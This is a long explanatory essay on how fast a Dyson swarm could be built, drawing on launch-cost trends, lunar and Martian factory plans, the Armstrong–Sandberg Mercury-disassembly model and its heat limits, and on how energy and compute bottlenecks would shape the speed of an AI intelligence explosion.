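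Google bases its hope for cheaper launches on SpaceX's record, in which the price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues start from $1,800 per kilogram after 400 tonnes. At that rate, the price would reach $200 after almost ten more doublings, when the total is about 370,000 tonnes. That would take 180 Starship flights a year for ten years. They expect the price to reach $200 by about 2035 but admit that the result is very sensitive to the starting point. The trend is also weak evidence for a vehicle as different as Starship, because it comes from fewer than a hundred successful launches of smaller rockets.

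Satellites also wear out. Starmind's would presumably last about five years, like the company's present ones, so keeping a million in service would take 200,000 new ones a year. SpaceX launched about 2,500 communication satellites in 2025. No factory yet mass-produces computing hardware for space, and Forethought expects chips to run short before launches do.

The old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave a haze of aluminium oxide. In a simulation that van Berkel describes, 10,000 tonnes of returning satellites a year changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by about 1.5 °C and affected the ozone hole. Even at Musk's low figure for satellite weight, five gigawatts of satellites replaced every five years would reach that amount. Operators could instead move dead satellites to higher orbits or recycle them, but either would take extra fuel and machinery.

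The rockets look less daunting for an automated economy. Putting 18 terawatts into orbit at Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt means launching 180 million tonnes. A Starship that flew once a day would carry about 55,000 tonnes a year, so 3,300 of them could do it in a year. Boeing builds that many 737s in about seven years. At Forethought's heavier figure, it would take about 13,000 rockets, which is still not many for an economy that can double its output of machinery within months. The weakest assumption is that each rocket could fly daily, since nobody has shown that a heat shield can survive such frequent use.

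### Seed factories on the Moon

All of these satellites still come from factories on Earth, so those factories and the rockets limit how fast the swarm can grow. Making the satellites from material already in space would remove that limit. The Moon is the nearest source, and launching from it takes a twentieth of the energy needed to launch from Earth. Because the Moon has no air, an electromagnetic track called a *mass driver* could launch cargo without rockets. If it accelerated the cargo at 100 times the Earth's gravity, the track could be less than three kilometres long. Launching one kilogram every second, or 31,500 tonnes a year, would take three megawatts if the track wasted no energy. In constant sunlight, 33 tonnes of present-day solar array could supply that, though most places on the Moon are dark for two weeks in every four.

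Shipping a whole industry to the Moon would be very expensive, so planners have looked for the smallest *seed factory* that could build the rest. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a 1980 NASA summer study, proposed landing 100 tonnes of machines that would mine lunar soil and make another 100 tonnes of equipment in a year. The factory would make 90 to 96% of its own mass. Earth would supply the remainder, mostly light parts that are hard to make, such as electronics and precision bearings.

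That remainder controls how far the factory can grow. After ten yearly doublings, the original 100 tonnes would have become about 100,000, and the Earth would have supplied 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes of parts. After twenty doublings the total would be about 100 million tonnes, with 4 to 10 million from Earth. Imports have to double every year along with the factory. Once the rockets reach their limit, growth stops being exponential:

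new equipment per year = mass landed per year ÷ share imported

If rockets can land 10,000 tonnes a year and 5% of the equipment comes from Earth, the factory can add at most 200,000 tonnes a year, however large it already is. Halving the imported share doubles that limit. The last few per cent are the hardest to replace, because they include computer chips.

In 2013, Philip Metzger, a physicist then at NASA, and colleagues proposed reducing the imports gradually. Their plan, in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, starts with crude machines that people operate from Earth. Each generation then makes more of its own parts until it needs no imports. They calculate that 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years could grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 robots. With 41 tonnes landed and faster manufacturing, the total could reach 40,000 tonnes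 and 100,000 robots.

These results differ widely because they depend heavily on manufacturing speeds that Metzger and colleagues had to assume. Nobody has run even one stage of such a factory on the Moon. Lunar soil has plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium but very little carbon, which steelmaking, plastics and many chemical processes need. Robots that could run an entire economy on Earth would solve part of the problem, since they could test and improve the seed there before launch. They would still have to find ways to make everything from a much more limited set of raw materials, or keep importing some of it.

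### A swarm built on Mars

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, by Jack Smith, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, puts the factories on Mars. They would make 5.5 billion satellites, which electromagnetic accelerators would launch into orbit around the planet. In one version, the satellites are mirrors that reflect sunlight to stations on Mars, which turn 21% of it into electricity and send the power to Earth. Smith expects construction to begin by 2040 and the swarm to supply 18.35 terawatts, the world's energy use in 2019, within fifty years.

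The summary also says that the swarm would capture 0.74 to 2.77% of the Sun's output, which cannot be right. Even 0.74% would be 155 billion times the 18.35 terawatts that Smith promises. His calculation near the start of the paper gives the correct share, about 0.000000000005%. The summary's percentages may instead describe the efficiency of the whole system, from the sunlight that the mirrors catch to the power delivered.

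Two other slips affect Smith's choice of planet. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but he uses 1.88, which is the length of Mars's year in Earth years. Sunlight at Mars is therefore about 50% stronger than he assumes. Building a swarm one centimetre thick with the area he gives would lower all the Earth's land by about a thousandth of a millimetre, but he puts the figure at 2.9 metres and rejects the Earth as a source of material partly for that reason.

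Smith prefers Mars to Mercury, the usual choice in faster proposals, mainly because Mars is easier to reach and has milder temperatures for people and electronics. His plan relies on human workers and equipment from Earth, which can leave only about every two years, when the planets line up. Mars's advantages matter when choosing where to send the first machines, but much less once a factory can build its own successors. A collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun would receive about 15 times as much light as one of the same size at Mars, throughout its working life.

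Smith's fifty-year plan looks slow mainly because it is meant to supply the Earth, so it stops at 18 terawatts. Each satellite has to deliver about 3.3 kilowatts, and going from one satellite to 5.5 billion takes 32 doublings, or one every year and a half, which is not especially slow. If a single satellite's worth of equipment doubled every year for fifty years, with all its power going into further growth, it would end up 200,000 times as powerful as Smith's whole swarm. Launch energy does not explain the fifty years. Leaving Mars takes about 13 MJ per kilogram, which each kilogram of the present-day array would generate in under four days, even in the weaker sunlight.

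## Building a Dyson swarm from Mercury or from asteroids

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to launch probes at every galaxy within reach. That would take far more power than the Martian swarm in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* would supply, so in their plan the collectors eventually surround the Sun. The builders get the material from Mercury and use up the whole planet in 31 years. Much of the later argument about how fast anyone could build a Dyson swarm starts from this plan. The full plan appears only in a preprint, and the published article cuts the eight pages on the launch to a paragraph, so peer review adds little to the case for the plan.

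### From one square kilometre to the whole planet

A sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. If builders turned half of Mercury's mass into collectors and spread them over that sphere, they would have 3.92 kilograms of material for each square metre, as much as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample. They expect the collectors to consist mostly of film about 0.001 millimetres thick, held in place by stiffer struts, so real collectors could be much lighter.

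The loop begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of it reaches the machines as power after losses in collecting, converting and beaming it, so the panels supply three gigawatts. A tenth of this runs the mass drivers, which need 9 megajoules to throw a kilogram of rock off the planet, so 33 kilograms leave every second. The other nine-tenths goes into refining or is lost. Half of the rock is usable, which is enough for just over four square metres of new collector a second. Making the collectors and moving them into the right orbit takes five years. They then beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

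In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, new collectors send back energy to lift more of Mercury's rock. The work takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the rock leaves in the last four years. Without energy from new collectors, the first square kilometre would need about 190 trillion years to lift the planet. Rational Animations, a video channel that adapted the plan for a general audience, stresses that the plan depends on keeping growth close to exponential. For that, the energy needed for each new collector must not rise as the work goes on. Lifting rock takes less energy as the planet shrinks, because its gravity weakens.

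Taking Mercury apart requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. Taking Jupiter apart would require 800 years of the Sun's total output. Carrigan sees a bootstrap problem with Jupiter, because the builders would need a working swarm to supply the energy for building one.

### How a five-year delay sets the pace

To add one square metre of collector, the mass drivers have to lift 7.8 kilograms of rock, which takes 71 MJ. A square metre already in orbit supplies 300 watts for lifting, so it delivers that energy in 2.7 days. In the same time it also supplies all the energy allowed for refining and losses. If the lifted rock became working collector with no delay, the swarm could double every two days.

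The delay changes this completely. If A is the area of collectors at work and T is the lag in years, then

yearly increase in A = r × (A as it was T years earlier)

where r is 135, the number of times a collector repays its energy in a year. Steady growth at a rate g then has to satisfy

g = r × e^(−gT)

which is the formula for production lags from the discussion of factories. With a lag of five years, g is 0.98 a year and the swarm doubles every eight and a half months. The lag is therefore much longer than the doubling time. While one batch of collectors waits to enter service, the swarm grows about 140-fold.

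The next table reruns the model with shorter lags. It allows for Mercury's weakening gravity but not yet for heat.

| Lag | Doubling time | Mercury gone after | Swarm complete after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8½ months | 35 years | 40 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years | 11 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 5.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 20 months | 21 months |

The first row gives 35 years, four more than Armstrong and Sandberg found. The equation comes within half a year of their result if each square metre of collector needs only 3.9 kilograms of rock instead of 7.8, so their simulation may have left out the half of the rock that is wasted at this step. The difference has little effect on the comparison. Cutting the lag from five years to six months makes the project about six times faster, whereas doubling the efficiency of the collectors would save only about three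 and a half years.

Starting with more power would also speed up construction. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay criticising the plan, suggests covering Mercury with panels before launching anything. Panels on the ground could enter service sooner because they need no launch or new orbit. The planet intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, more than 9,000 times what humanity uses. The essay's figure of 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts is 26 times too low. Once panels covered the planet, the loop would need only about 18 more years with the five-year lag.

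The model allows a generous 180 MJ for each kilogram of finished collector, more than twice the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium today. But it does not model mines, refineries or mass drivers, and assumes there are always enough of them to use the available power. In the first row of the table, more than three-quarters of Mercury leaves in the final year, which means lifting nearly 400 tonnes an hour from every square metre of the original surface. A deep open-pit mine removes perhaps a few hundred tonnes per square metre over its lifetime. The shorter lags require this equipment to multiply even faster, so those results show how fast the energy supply would let the work go if there were enough machines.

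### The heat of taking a planet apart

Any power that turns into heat on Mercury has to leave through the planet's surface. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates from the Stefan–Boltzmann law that if the Sun's full output became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The plan never reaches this upper limit. With a five-year lag, only about 0.5% of the collectors are working when the last of the rock leaves, and they deliver 6 × 10²³ watts. But if nine-tenths of that became heat on Mercury, the surface would still reach about 19,000 K, more than three times as hot as the surface of the Sun.

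The essay then chooses temperatures that machines or rock might withstand and works out how long removal would take. It assumes that half the power does the lifting and half becomes heat, which is kinder to the plan than the one-tenth in the original. The heat that the surface can radiate then equals the power available for lifting, so

time = energy to lift the planet ÷ (σ × A × T⁴)

where A is now the area of Mercury's surface and T its temperature. The essay leaves this area fixed, and notes that it would really shrink. The last column of the table allows for that. As the planet shrinks, its surface and the energy needed per kilogram fall in the same proportion, so it loses mass at a steady rate and the whole job takes five-thirds as long.

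| Surface temperature | What happens there | Time, fixed surface | Time, shrinking planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock and iron stay solid | 13,500 years | 22,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 840 years | 1,400 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 170 years | 280 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant known solid, a carbide of tantalum and hafnium, melts | 53 years | 88 years |

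These times are proportional to the heat released for each joule of lifting. They would be nine times as long if nine-tenths of the power became heat on the planet, as it might with Armstrong and Sandberg's allowance, and one-ninth as long if refining took place in orbit and the mass drivers wasted only a tenth of their power. Removing Mercury in 31 years at 1,000 K would require keeping the heat below about one seven-hundredth of the energy that goes into lifting. No existing machine of this kind comes close to that, although Armstrong and Sandberg cite work suggesting that superconducting launchers could in theory waste almost nothing.

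On the original schedule, the surface would reach 1,000 K after about 23 years, so most of the schedule would have passed before heat became a problem. By then the swarm would supply about 260,000 times as much power as humanity uses today, and it could keep growing. With the surface at 1,000 K and half the power used to lift rock, Mercury could lose about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, and the collectors made from one year's rock would deliver 300 million times humanity's present power. The heat limit would make using up the whole planet very slow, but it would barely delay a swarm that captures a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output, because that swarm needs so little of Mercury.

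### Whether the plan breaks the second law

A commenter on Rational Animations' script raised the heat problem and also claimed, more drastically, that the plan violates the second law of thermodynamics. Sandberg and Kokotajlo both took part in a long argument on another forum that began with the same claim.

The objection correctly assumes that no arrangement of mirrors and lenses can make an object hotter than the source of the light. If one could, heat would flow by itself from a cooler body to a hotter one, and an engine running between the two could produce work from nothing. At most, mirrors could surround Mercury with images of the Sun and warm it to about 5,800 K, the temperature of the Sun's surface. The planet would then receive 4.7 × 10²¹ watts. The commenter gave a much lower ceiling of 2 × 10¹⁸ watts, using a ratio of 200 billion between the squares of the two radii. The Sun's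 radius is 285 times Mercury's, so the correct ratio is about 81,000. At its peak, the plan delivers more than a hundred times the power that even the correct ceiling allows, so it would fail if it relied on mirrors alone.

The large mirrors in the preprint concentrate sunlight on heat engines or solar cells in space, not on Mercury, though their mention may have caused the confusion. As Sandberg replied, the collectors turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves and send those to Mercury. Electrical energy can heat an object to any temperature, which is why a solar panel can power a welding arc hotter than the Sun's surface.

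The collectors satisfy the second law of thermodynamics because they discard most of the energy as low-temperature heat. Entropy, which cannot decrease overall, is roughly heat divided by temperature. A joule of heat from the Sun at 5,800 K brings in about 0.0002 joules per kelvin of entropy. If two-thirds of that joule leaves the collector at 300 K, it carries away 0.0022 joules per kelvin, over ten times as much, however the remaining third is used. An engine running on the temperature difference between a very hot Mercury and the cooler Sun could return at most the work the builders used to heat Mercury.

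The critic did not accept this, but also argued that machines on the surface would melt, which would be a problem even if the critic were wrong on the first point. Kokotajlo, who had defended the plan, agreed that this was a real difficulty and asked for a version that dealt with it. The critic replied that the radiators would need more than a billion times Mercury's surface area. This is also too pessimistic. Radiators at 1,000 K would need about 130,000 times the planet's area to shed nine-tenths of 6 × 10²³ watts. That is still far too much to build on Mercury, and nobody in the discussion proposed a way to carry the heat to radiators in orbit fast enough.

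*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers several other ways around the limit. Storing the heat inside the planet would fail because heat spreads only about 25 metres through rock in a decade. Even if the heat spread evenly, the Sun's full output would warm all of Mercury by more than two degrees a second. Radiators hung from rings around the planet would enlarge its surface, but the essay has no estimate of what it would take to keep the rings stable.

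A more promising idea is to throw rock only a few hundred metres up, into the path of a heavy metal scoop that swings past the planet at close to escape speed. The scoop carries the rock away and radiates the heat of the impact in space. The essay estimates that this would be about half as efficient as perfect lifting, and that most of the energy loss would occur well away from the surface. It leaves open how large the scoop must be to survive a collision at four kilometres a second and how soon it could return for another load.

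Another option in the essay is to let the planet boil. At 97,000 K, the average iron atom moves at 6 kilometres a second, faster than Mercury's escape speed of 4.3. But a builder with enough power to do this already has a Dyson swarm, and would have to catch the vapour before it spread around the Sun.

### Foil collectors and asteroids

Sandberg also replied that since 2013 he had come to prefer collectors made of very light foil, which need several orders of magnitude less material. This changes the problem more than the other replies do, because the largest asteroids would then supply enough material and Mercury could be left intact. He granted that the need to remove heat could slow mining concentrated in one place, but saw this as another reason to spread the work across the asteroid belt.

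The next table shows what it would take to cover a full sphere at Mercury's distance with sheets of different weights.

| Collector | Weight per square metre | Total mass | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg's budget | 3.92 kg | 1.7 × 10²³ kg | Half of Mercury |
| As light as Binder's solar film | 100 g | 4.2 × 10²¹ kg | 1.8 times the asteroid belt |
| Iron film 0.001 mm thick | 7.9 g | 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg | A third of Ceres, or a thousandth of Mercury |
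| Mirror foil that sunlight alone can hold up | 1.5 g | 6 × 10¹⁹ kg | 7% of Ceres |

Ceres is the largest asteroid. The third row uses the film thickness that Armstrong and Sandberg expected, so the lighter swarm needs no new material. But that row leaves out the struts and the equipment that turns light into power. A bare iron film can only reflect sunlight or warm up. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would run at about 630 K, too hot for ordinary solar cells, so the builders would probably need heat engines with pipes and radiators. If these weighed ten times as much as the film, the swarm would need more mass than the asteroid belt contains, but only about 1% of Mercury's mass.

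With film this light, even Mercury becomes a practical source. Lifting a thousandth of the planet's mass at a surface temperature of 1,000 K takes 22 years if half the power becomes heat, and 45 years if half the rock is also unusable. Mass drivers that wasted only a tenth of their power would cut the 45 years to five.

Using many asteroids also saves time. The energy needed to pull a body apart grows with the fifth power of its radius, as *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* notes, while its surface area grows only with the square. For bodies of the same density, the shortest removal time at a given temperature is therefore proportional to mass. Taking apart a hundred equal asteroids at once would take a hundredth of the time needed for one asteroid of the same total mass. Launching material from Ceres takes only about 0.13 MJ per kilogram, a seventieth as much as from Mercury. Refining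 the material takes far more energy than launching it from Ceres, so refining would have to happen in space, next to large radiators.

But the belt is far from where the collectors have to work. A full sphere at Ceres's distance from the Sun would have about 50 times the area of one at Mercury's, and even the iron film would then weigh seven times as much as the entire belt, so the film has to travel inwards. Slowing it by 9 kilometres a second, enough for it to fall to Mercury's orbit, takes 41 MJ per kilogram, more than four times the energy needed to leave Mercury. The essay suggests that the collectors could sail in on sunlight instead. That would take about three years for a perfectly reflecting film of 7.9 grams per square metre.

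A three-year journey matters because the lag limits how fast the swarm can grow. With Armstrong and Sandberg's allowance of 180 MJ per kilogram, a square metre of the film collects as much energy as was used to produce it in eight minutes. The delay equation then gives a completion time of two and a half years for a six-month lag and twelve years for a three-year lag. Both figures are too optimistic because the equation omits the factories, which would take most of the effort when the film recovers its energy so quickly. The figures still show that asteroids, although easier to take apart, could be slower to use than Mercury during the phase of rapid growth. A builder might start at Mercury and, once heat became a problem there, turn to the asteroid belt.

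The composition of the asteroids is a smaller difficulty. Ceres is largely rock, clay and ice, and probably contains too little iron to supply a third of its mass as film. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using metallic and silicate asteroids instead. It reports rebuilding the 2013 model for asteroids, accounting for refining, and trying different construction times, which gave a range of 20 to 60 years for a full swarm. The post describes this range as a subjective opinion. Nobody else can check it because the author has not published the model, partly out of concern that it might be dangerous to show that swarms are easier to build than people think.

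Commenters criticized it as both too slow and too optimistic. One argued that, ignoring heat, a colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month could grow to Mercury's mass in about four years. The author agreed that five years was too long a construction time for advanced robots and guessed at days or weeks, but thought that a rare material might then limit the pace, such as the argon that some spacecraft engines use. Another commenter compared the gap between today's research on space mining and a self-replicating factory in space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. The first objection is about growth after the seed works, and the second is about how long the seed would take to design.

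### A swarm within eight years

Kokotajlo claimed that building a Dyson swarm within eight years would not break any known law of physics. With mature technology, he thought even less than a year was plausible, depending on how fast tiny replicators could copy themselves. He expected it to cost little, since a seed would grow into everything else. His opponent thought there was an 80% chance that physics rules out replicators that fast, because they would have to take apart a planet like Mercury within months. The opponent also objected that events in Kokotajlo's scenario escalated too quickly and that the plan would have to work perfectly the first time.

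Kokotajlo replied by citing the 2013 plan, which he remembered as taking 30 years with a doubling time of five years. He reasoned that the project might take three years if the doubling time were six months, or six months if it were one month. He offered two pieces of evidence that industry could double in a month: grass, which he recalled as doubling about that fast, and car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars every year. He denied that the plan had to go perfectly. His opponent admitted underestimating what replicators could do.

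However, the five years are a lag, and Kokotajlo's shortcut gives times that are too short. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes 55 doublings. At one every six months, that is 28 years, and at one a month it is four and a half. If he meant six months and one month as lags, the delay equation gives about six years and 21 months respectively. To finish in eight years, the swarm would have to double every seven and a half weeks. According to the equation, a lag of about eight months would allow this. Grass doubles fast enough but, like algae, makes none of the equipment a swarm needs. The car factory is a better example of heavy industry, and an economy that doubled once a year would take 55 years to complete the swarm.

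His opponent's figure of 80% has no calculation behind it either, and the physical limits don't fully support either of them. If the swarm used half of Mercury, heat would rule out eight years for any launcher that wasted much of its power, since removing the planet would take 88 years even with its surface at 4,000 K. If the swarm were made of foil, heat would allow eight years, but a complete industry in space, with its mines, refineries and launchers, would have to double in under two months, and whether it could is an open question. Binder's central range for an economy on Earth that uses known production methods is four to eight months, which would spread 55 doublings over 18 to 37 years. Finishing in eight years would require manufacturing to grow well beyond any rate he derives from existing factories, and the eight years would begin only once somebody had a working seed.

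### Scheduling, collisions and repairs

Sandberg wrote that he was less worried about heat in this plan than about how many machines of each kind the builders should make at each moment. The 2013 model has a single stock of collectors, but a real project would also have to expand its drills, smelters, mass drivers and tugs. The builders would waste power if they had too few mass drivers, but any they didn't need would use material that could have become collectors. In Binder's model of the American economy, this kind of problem makes the first doubling of energy much slower than later ones. Nobody has published a comparable model for Mercury or the asteroids.

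The machines also have to avoid colliding with each other. In another online discussion of the plan, one commenter argued that coordination would become unmanageable in a very large swarm, noting that Intel had celebrated flying 500 drones at once in 2016 as a breakthrough. Another replied that each machine needs to follow only its neighbours, as birds do in a flock. This is a reasonable answer to the collision problem, as long as every machine can still steer.

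Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates what happens when they can't. Lacki, an astronomer with the search project Breakthrough Listen, considers a swarm whose members move on random orbits in a thick shell. A typical collector then collides with another after about

orbital period ÷ (2π × F)

where F is the share of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is two months. At Mercury's distance, where an orbit takes 88 days, it is two weeks. Each collision scatters fragments fast enough to destroy other collectors, so the destruction accelerates, and Lacki estimates that the complete swarm at the Earth's distance could break up within a few days. Arranging the collectors in orderly belts makes collisions gentler but no rarer, once the orbits have become random enough to cross.

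Armstrong and Sandberg regard collisions as a minor problem, because suitable orbits exist and the collectors have plenty of energy for small corrections. This is compatible with Lacki's view, which concerns a swarm that has lost its guidance. Jupiter's pull would take about 150,000 years to carry collectors at the Earth's distance through a full cycle of orbital changes, so the planets pose no urgent threat to a swarm under construction, but steering failures could. Since the time to a collision depends on F, a swarm that covers 1% of the sky at Mercury's distance would have nearly four years to deal with such failures, while a full swarm would have only two weeks.

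Foil makes steering more demanding. Sunlight pushes on a mirror of 7.9 grams per square metre with about a fifth of the force of the Sun's gravity, so a sheet that starts to tumble soon leaves its orbit. At about 1.5 grams per square metre, the push of sunlight balances gravity, so the sheet can hover in place instead of orbiting. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, uses a simplified model to show that a swarm of such hovering reflectors is normally unstable but could in principle stabilise itself if it formed a dense cloud. Hovering sheets need not cross each other's paths, which Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, calls an elegant solution. He adds that a sheet could lose its balance if its steering or reflectivity got worse.

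The 2013 model doesn't include repairs. This omission hardly matters while the swarm doubles every few months, but it does once the swarm is finished. If each collector covered a square kilometre and 1% of them failed each year, about 13 million would fail every second, and other machines would have to find and remove each one before it hit other collectors.

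## What the limits mean for the speed of an intelligence explosion

Most plans for a Dyson swarm would take decades to carry out, and in Binder's model of the transition the economy needs about four years to double its energy supply. Better software, by contrast, can spread almost immediately. Slow construction would hardly delay an intelligence explosion if AI can keep improving without new hardware. Otherwise, its speed would depend on how quickly chips and power stations could be built.

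### Better software, better chips and more chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. AI can improve its own software, including training methods and data. It can design better chips. With robots, it can also make more chips and run the mines, factories and power stations needed to produce them. The paper measures progress by *effective compute*, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Recently, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an improvement roughly as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models.

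| What AI improves | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute | Chance that this loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 10¹² | 50% |
| Chip designs | Many months to produce a large stock | 10⁶ | 65% |
| Number of chips | Years to build factories | 10⁵ on Earth, 10¹⁴ with all the Sun's output | 80% |

A loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. For software, Davidson and colleagues estimate 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive work, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so software progress could easily fail to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many chip factories, as long as there is enough ore and energy. Davidson and colleagues call their estimates very rough, and they leave out regulation and war.

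The estimate of a trillionfold gain in software is uncertain too. It assumes that a model as capable as the best human experts would at first take 10²⁹ operations to train. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning, which suggests room for a 100,000-fold improvement. The remaining factor of ten million is a guess at how far algorithms could surpass the brain.

Better software needs no ore and adds no heat if the chips stay the same. Chip designs have to respect *Landauer's limit*, the least heat a conventional computer can release when it erases one bit of information:

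heat per bit = 0.69 × k × T

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the chip. At 300 K, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cooler chips can waste less energy, but they need larger radiators. Halving the temperature halves the limit, while each square metre of radiator sheds only a sixteenth as much heat, so the same radiator supports an eighth as much computing.

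Making more chips is subject to all the limits on industry, from ore to waste heat. Even apart from these limits, Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion, because physical tasks are more varied than AI research and recordings of people doing them are scarce and expensive to collect. They also expect it to run more slowly, because factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train, and robots improve more slowly than AI. They estimate doubling times of a year or less for the efficiency of algorithms, about two years for chips' computing per dollar, and one to four years for robot technology. The estimates for chips and robots overlap, so construction time is a better reason to expect a slow start than the pace of invention. Once industry expands, it speeds up AI by supplying more energy and chips.

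### How much electricity is left for computing

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity, which implies a world total of about 32,000 TWh. World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. If it grows at that rate each year to 2030, the 2025 total was about 27,000 TWh, or 3.1 terawatts on average.

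Data centres would have to grow 56-fold to use all of that, which takes 5.8 doublings. Because "around 3%" is rounded, the true number of doublings could be from 5.6 to 6.1. The table compares this with larger amounts of power.

| Data centres would use | Doublings from 55 GW | Growing 17% a year | Growing 50% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of today's electricity | 5.8 | 26 years | 10 years | 6 years |
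| As much energy as humanity uses | 8.3 | 37 years | 14 years | 8 years |
| 1 petawatt | 14 | 62 years | 24 years | 14 years |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 21 | 93 years | 36 years | 21 years |

Electricity use grew by 17% in 2025 across all data centres and by 50% in those focused on AI. Binder expects an economy run by robots to double every year. Davidson and colleagues think a 100,000-fold increase in chips is possible on Earth. If that increase started from 55 gigawatts and chips became no more efficient, it would take 5.5 petawatts, about as much as Binder's film would deliver if it covered all the land.

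Computing capacity is growing much faster than electricity use, largely because newer chips do more computing per watt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If power use grew that fast, within three and a half years data centres would need as much electricity as the whole world uses today.

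Money might run short before electricity does. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. If spending had to grow 56-fold from its 2025 level, along with power, it would reach about $22 trillion a year. All the private equipment and structures in Binder's accounts of the American economy are worth only about $27 trillion. Cheaper chips would reduce the spending needed, but spending that much would probably require AI to raise the output of the whole economy first.

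For now, shortages are slowing construction. The IEA expects memory chips for AI to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027, and customers have to place orders a year or more ahead for the machines that print advanced chips. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Companies that build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for the grid need 30–70% more capacity than their data centres use. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Data centres in orbit could avoid grid delays and local opposition, but they would need the same chips.

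Data centres still use less than 2% of the world's electricity, so computing could grow through several doublings by outbidding other users for power, without an industrial explosion. After that, its power use could grow only as fast as the power supply. Software may have more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by 56 in under four years, the same gain as using 56 times as much power with today's chips.

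### The dispute over experiments

Sceptics doubt that software could keep up this pace without more hardware. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training takes computing power. If the number of chips stays fixed, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance may need more experiments than the last.

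The ρ in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of regulation can also describe this bottleneck, as a measure of how well cognitive work and computing replace each other. If ρ is negative, even unlimited cognitive work can speed up progress only to a certain point. If both inputs have equal weight in the formula, the limit is

greatest speed-up = 2^(−1 ÷ ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the speed-ups in the next table. The last column assumes that algorithms currently triple in efficiency each year and that ideas do not get harder to find.

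| ρ | Greatest speed-up | Shortest time for a thousandfold gain from software alone |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3 years |
| −0.4 | 6 | 13 months |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 weeks |
| −0.1 | 1,000 | 2 days |

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, argued from a figure of about −0.4 for American manufacturing that any software explosion would soon end. Yet at today's rates of growth in both software and hardware, a thousandfold gain takes about three years. Even at −0.4, unlimited researchers could at first advance AI nearly three times as fast as it advances now. In the last two rows, the three months it takes to train a new model could limit progress more than the experiments do.

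Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists measured those figures in settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would increase cognitive work by many orders of magnitude. The figures also reflect the effect of adding workers, without accounting for workers becoming smarter. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

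More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips. Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that computing power for these grows no faster than the models do. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the number of such experiments. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require large experiments, but weaker evidence that hardware doesn't matter, since total computing power grew enormously during those years.

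Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it finds a speed limit below about 30 times today's pace somewhat implausible. This judgment is based on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, not on measurements. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

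Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in how four AI companies divided their budgets between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. In their model,

yearly improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

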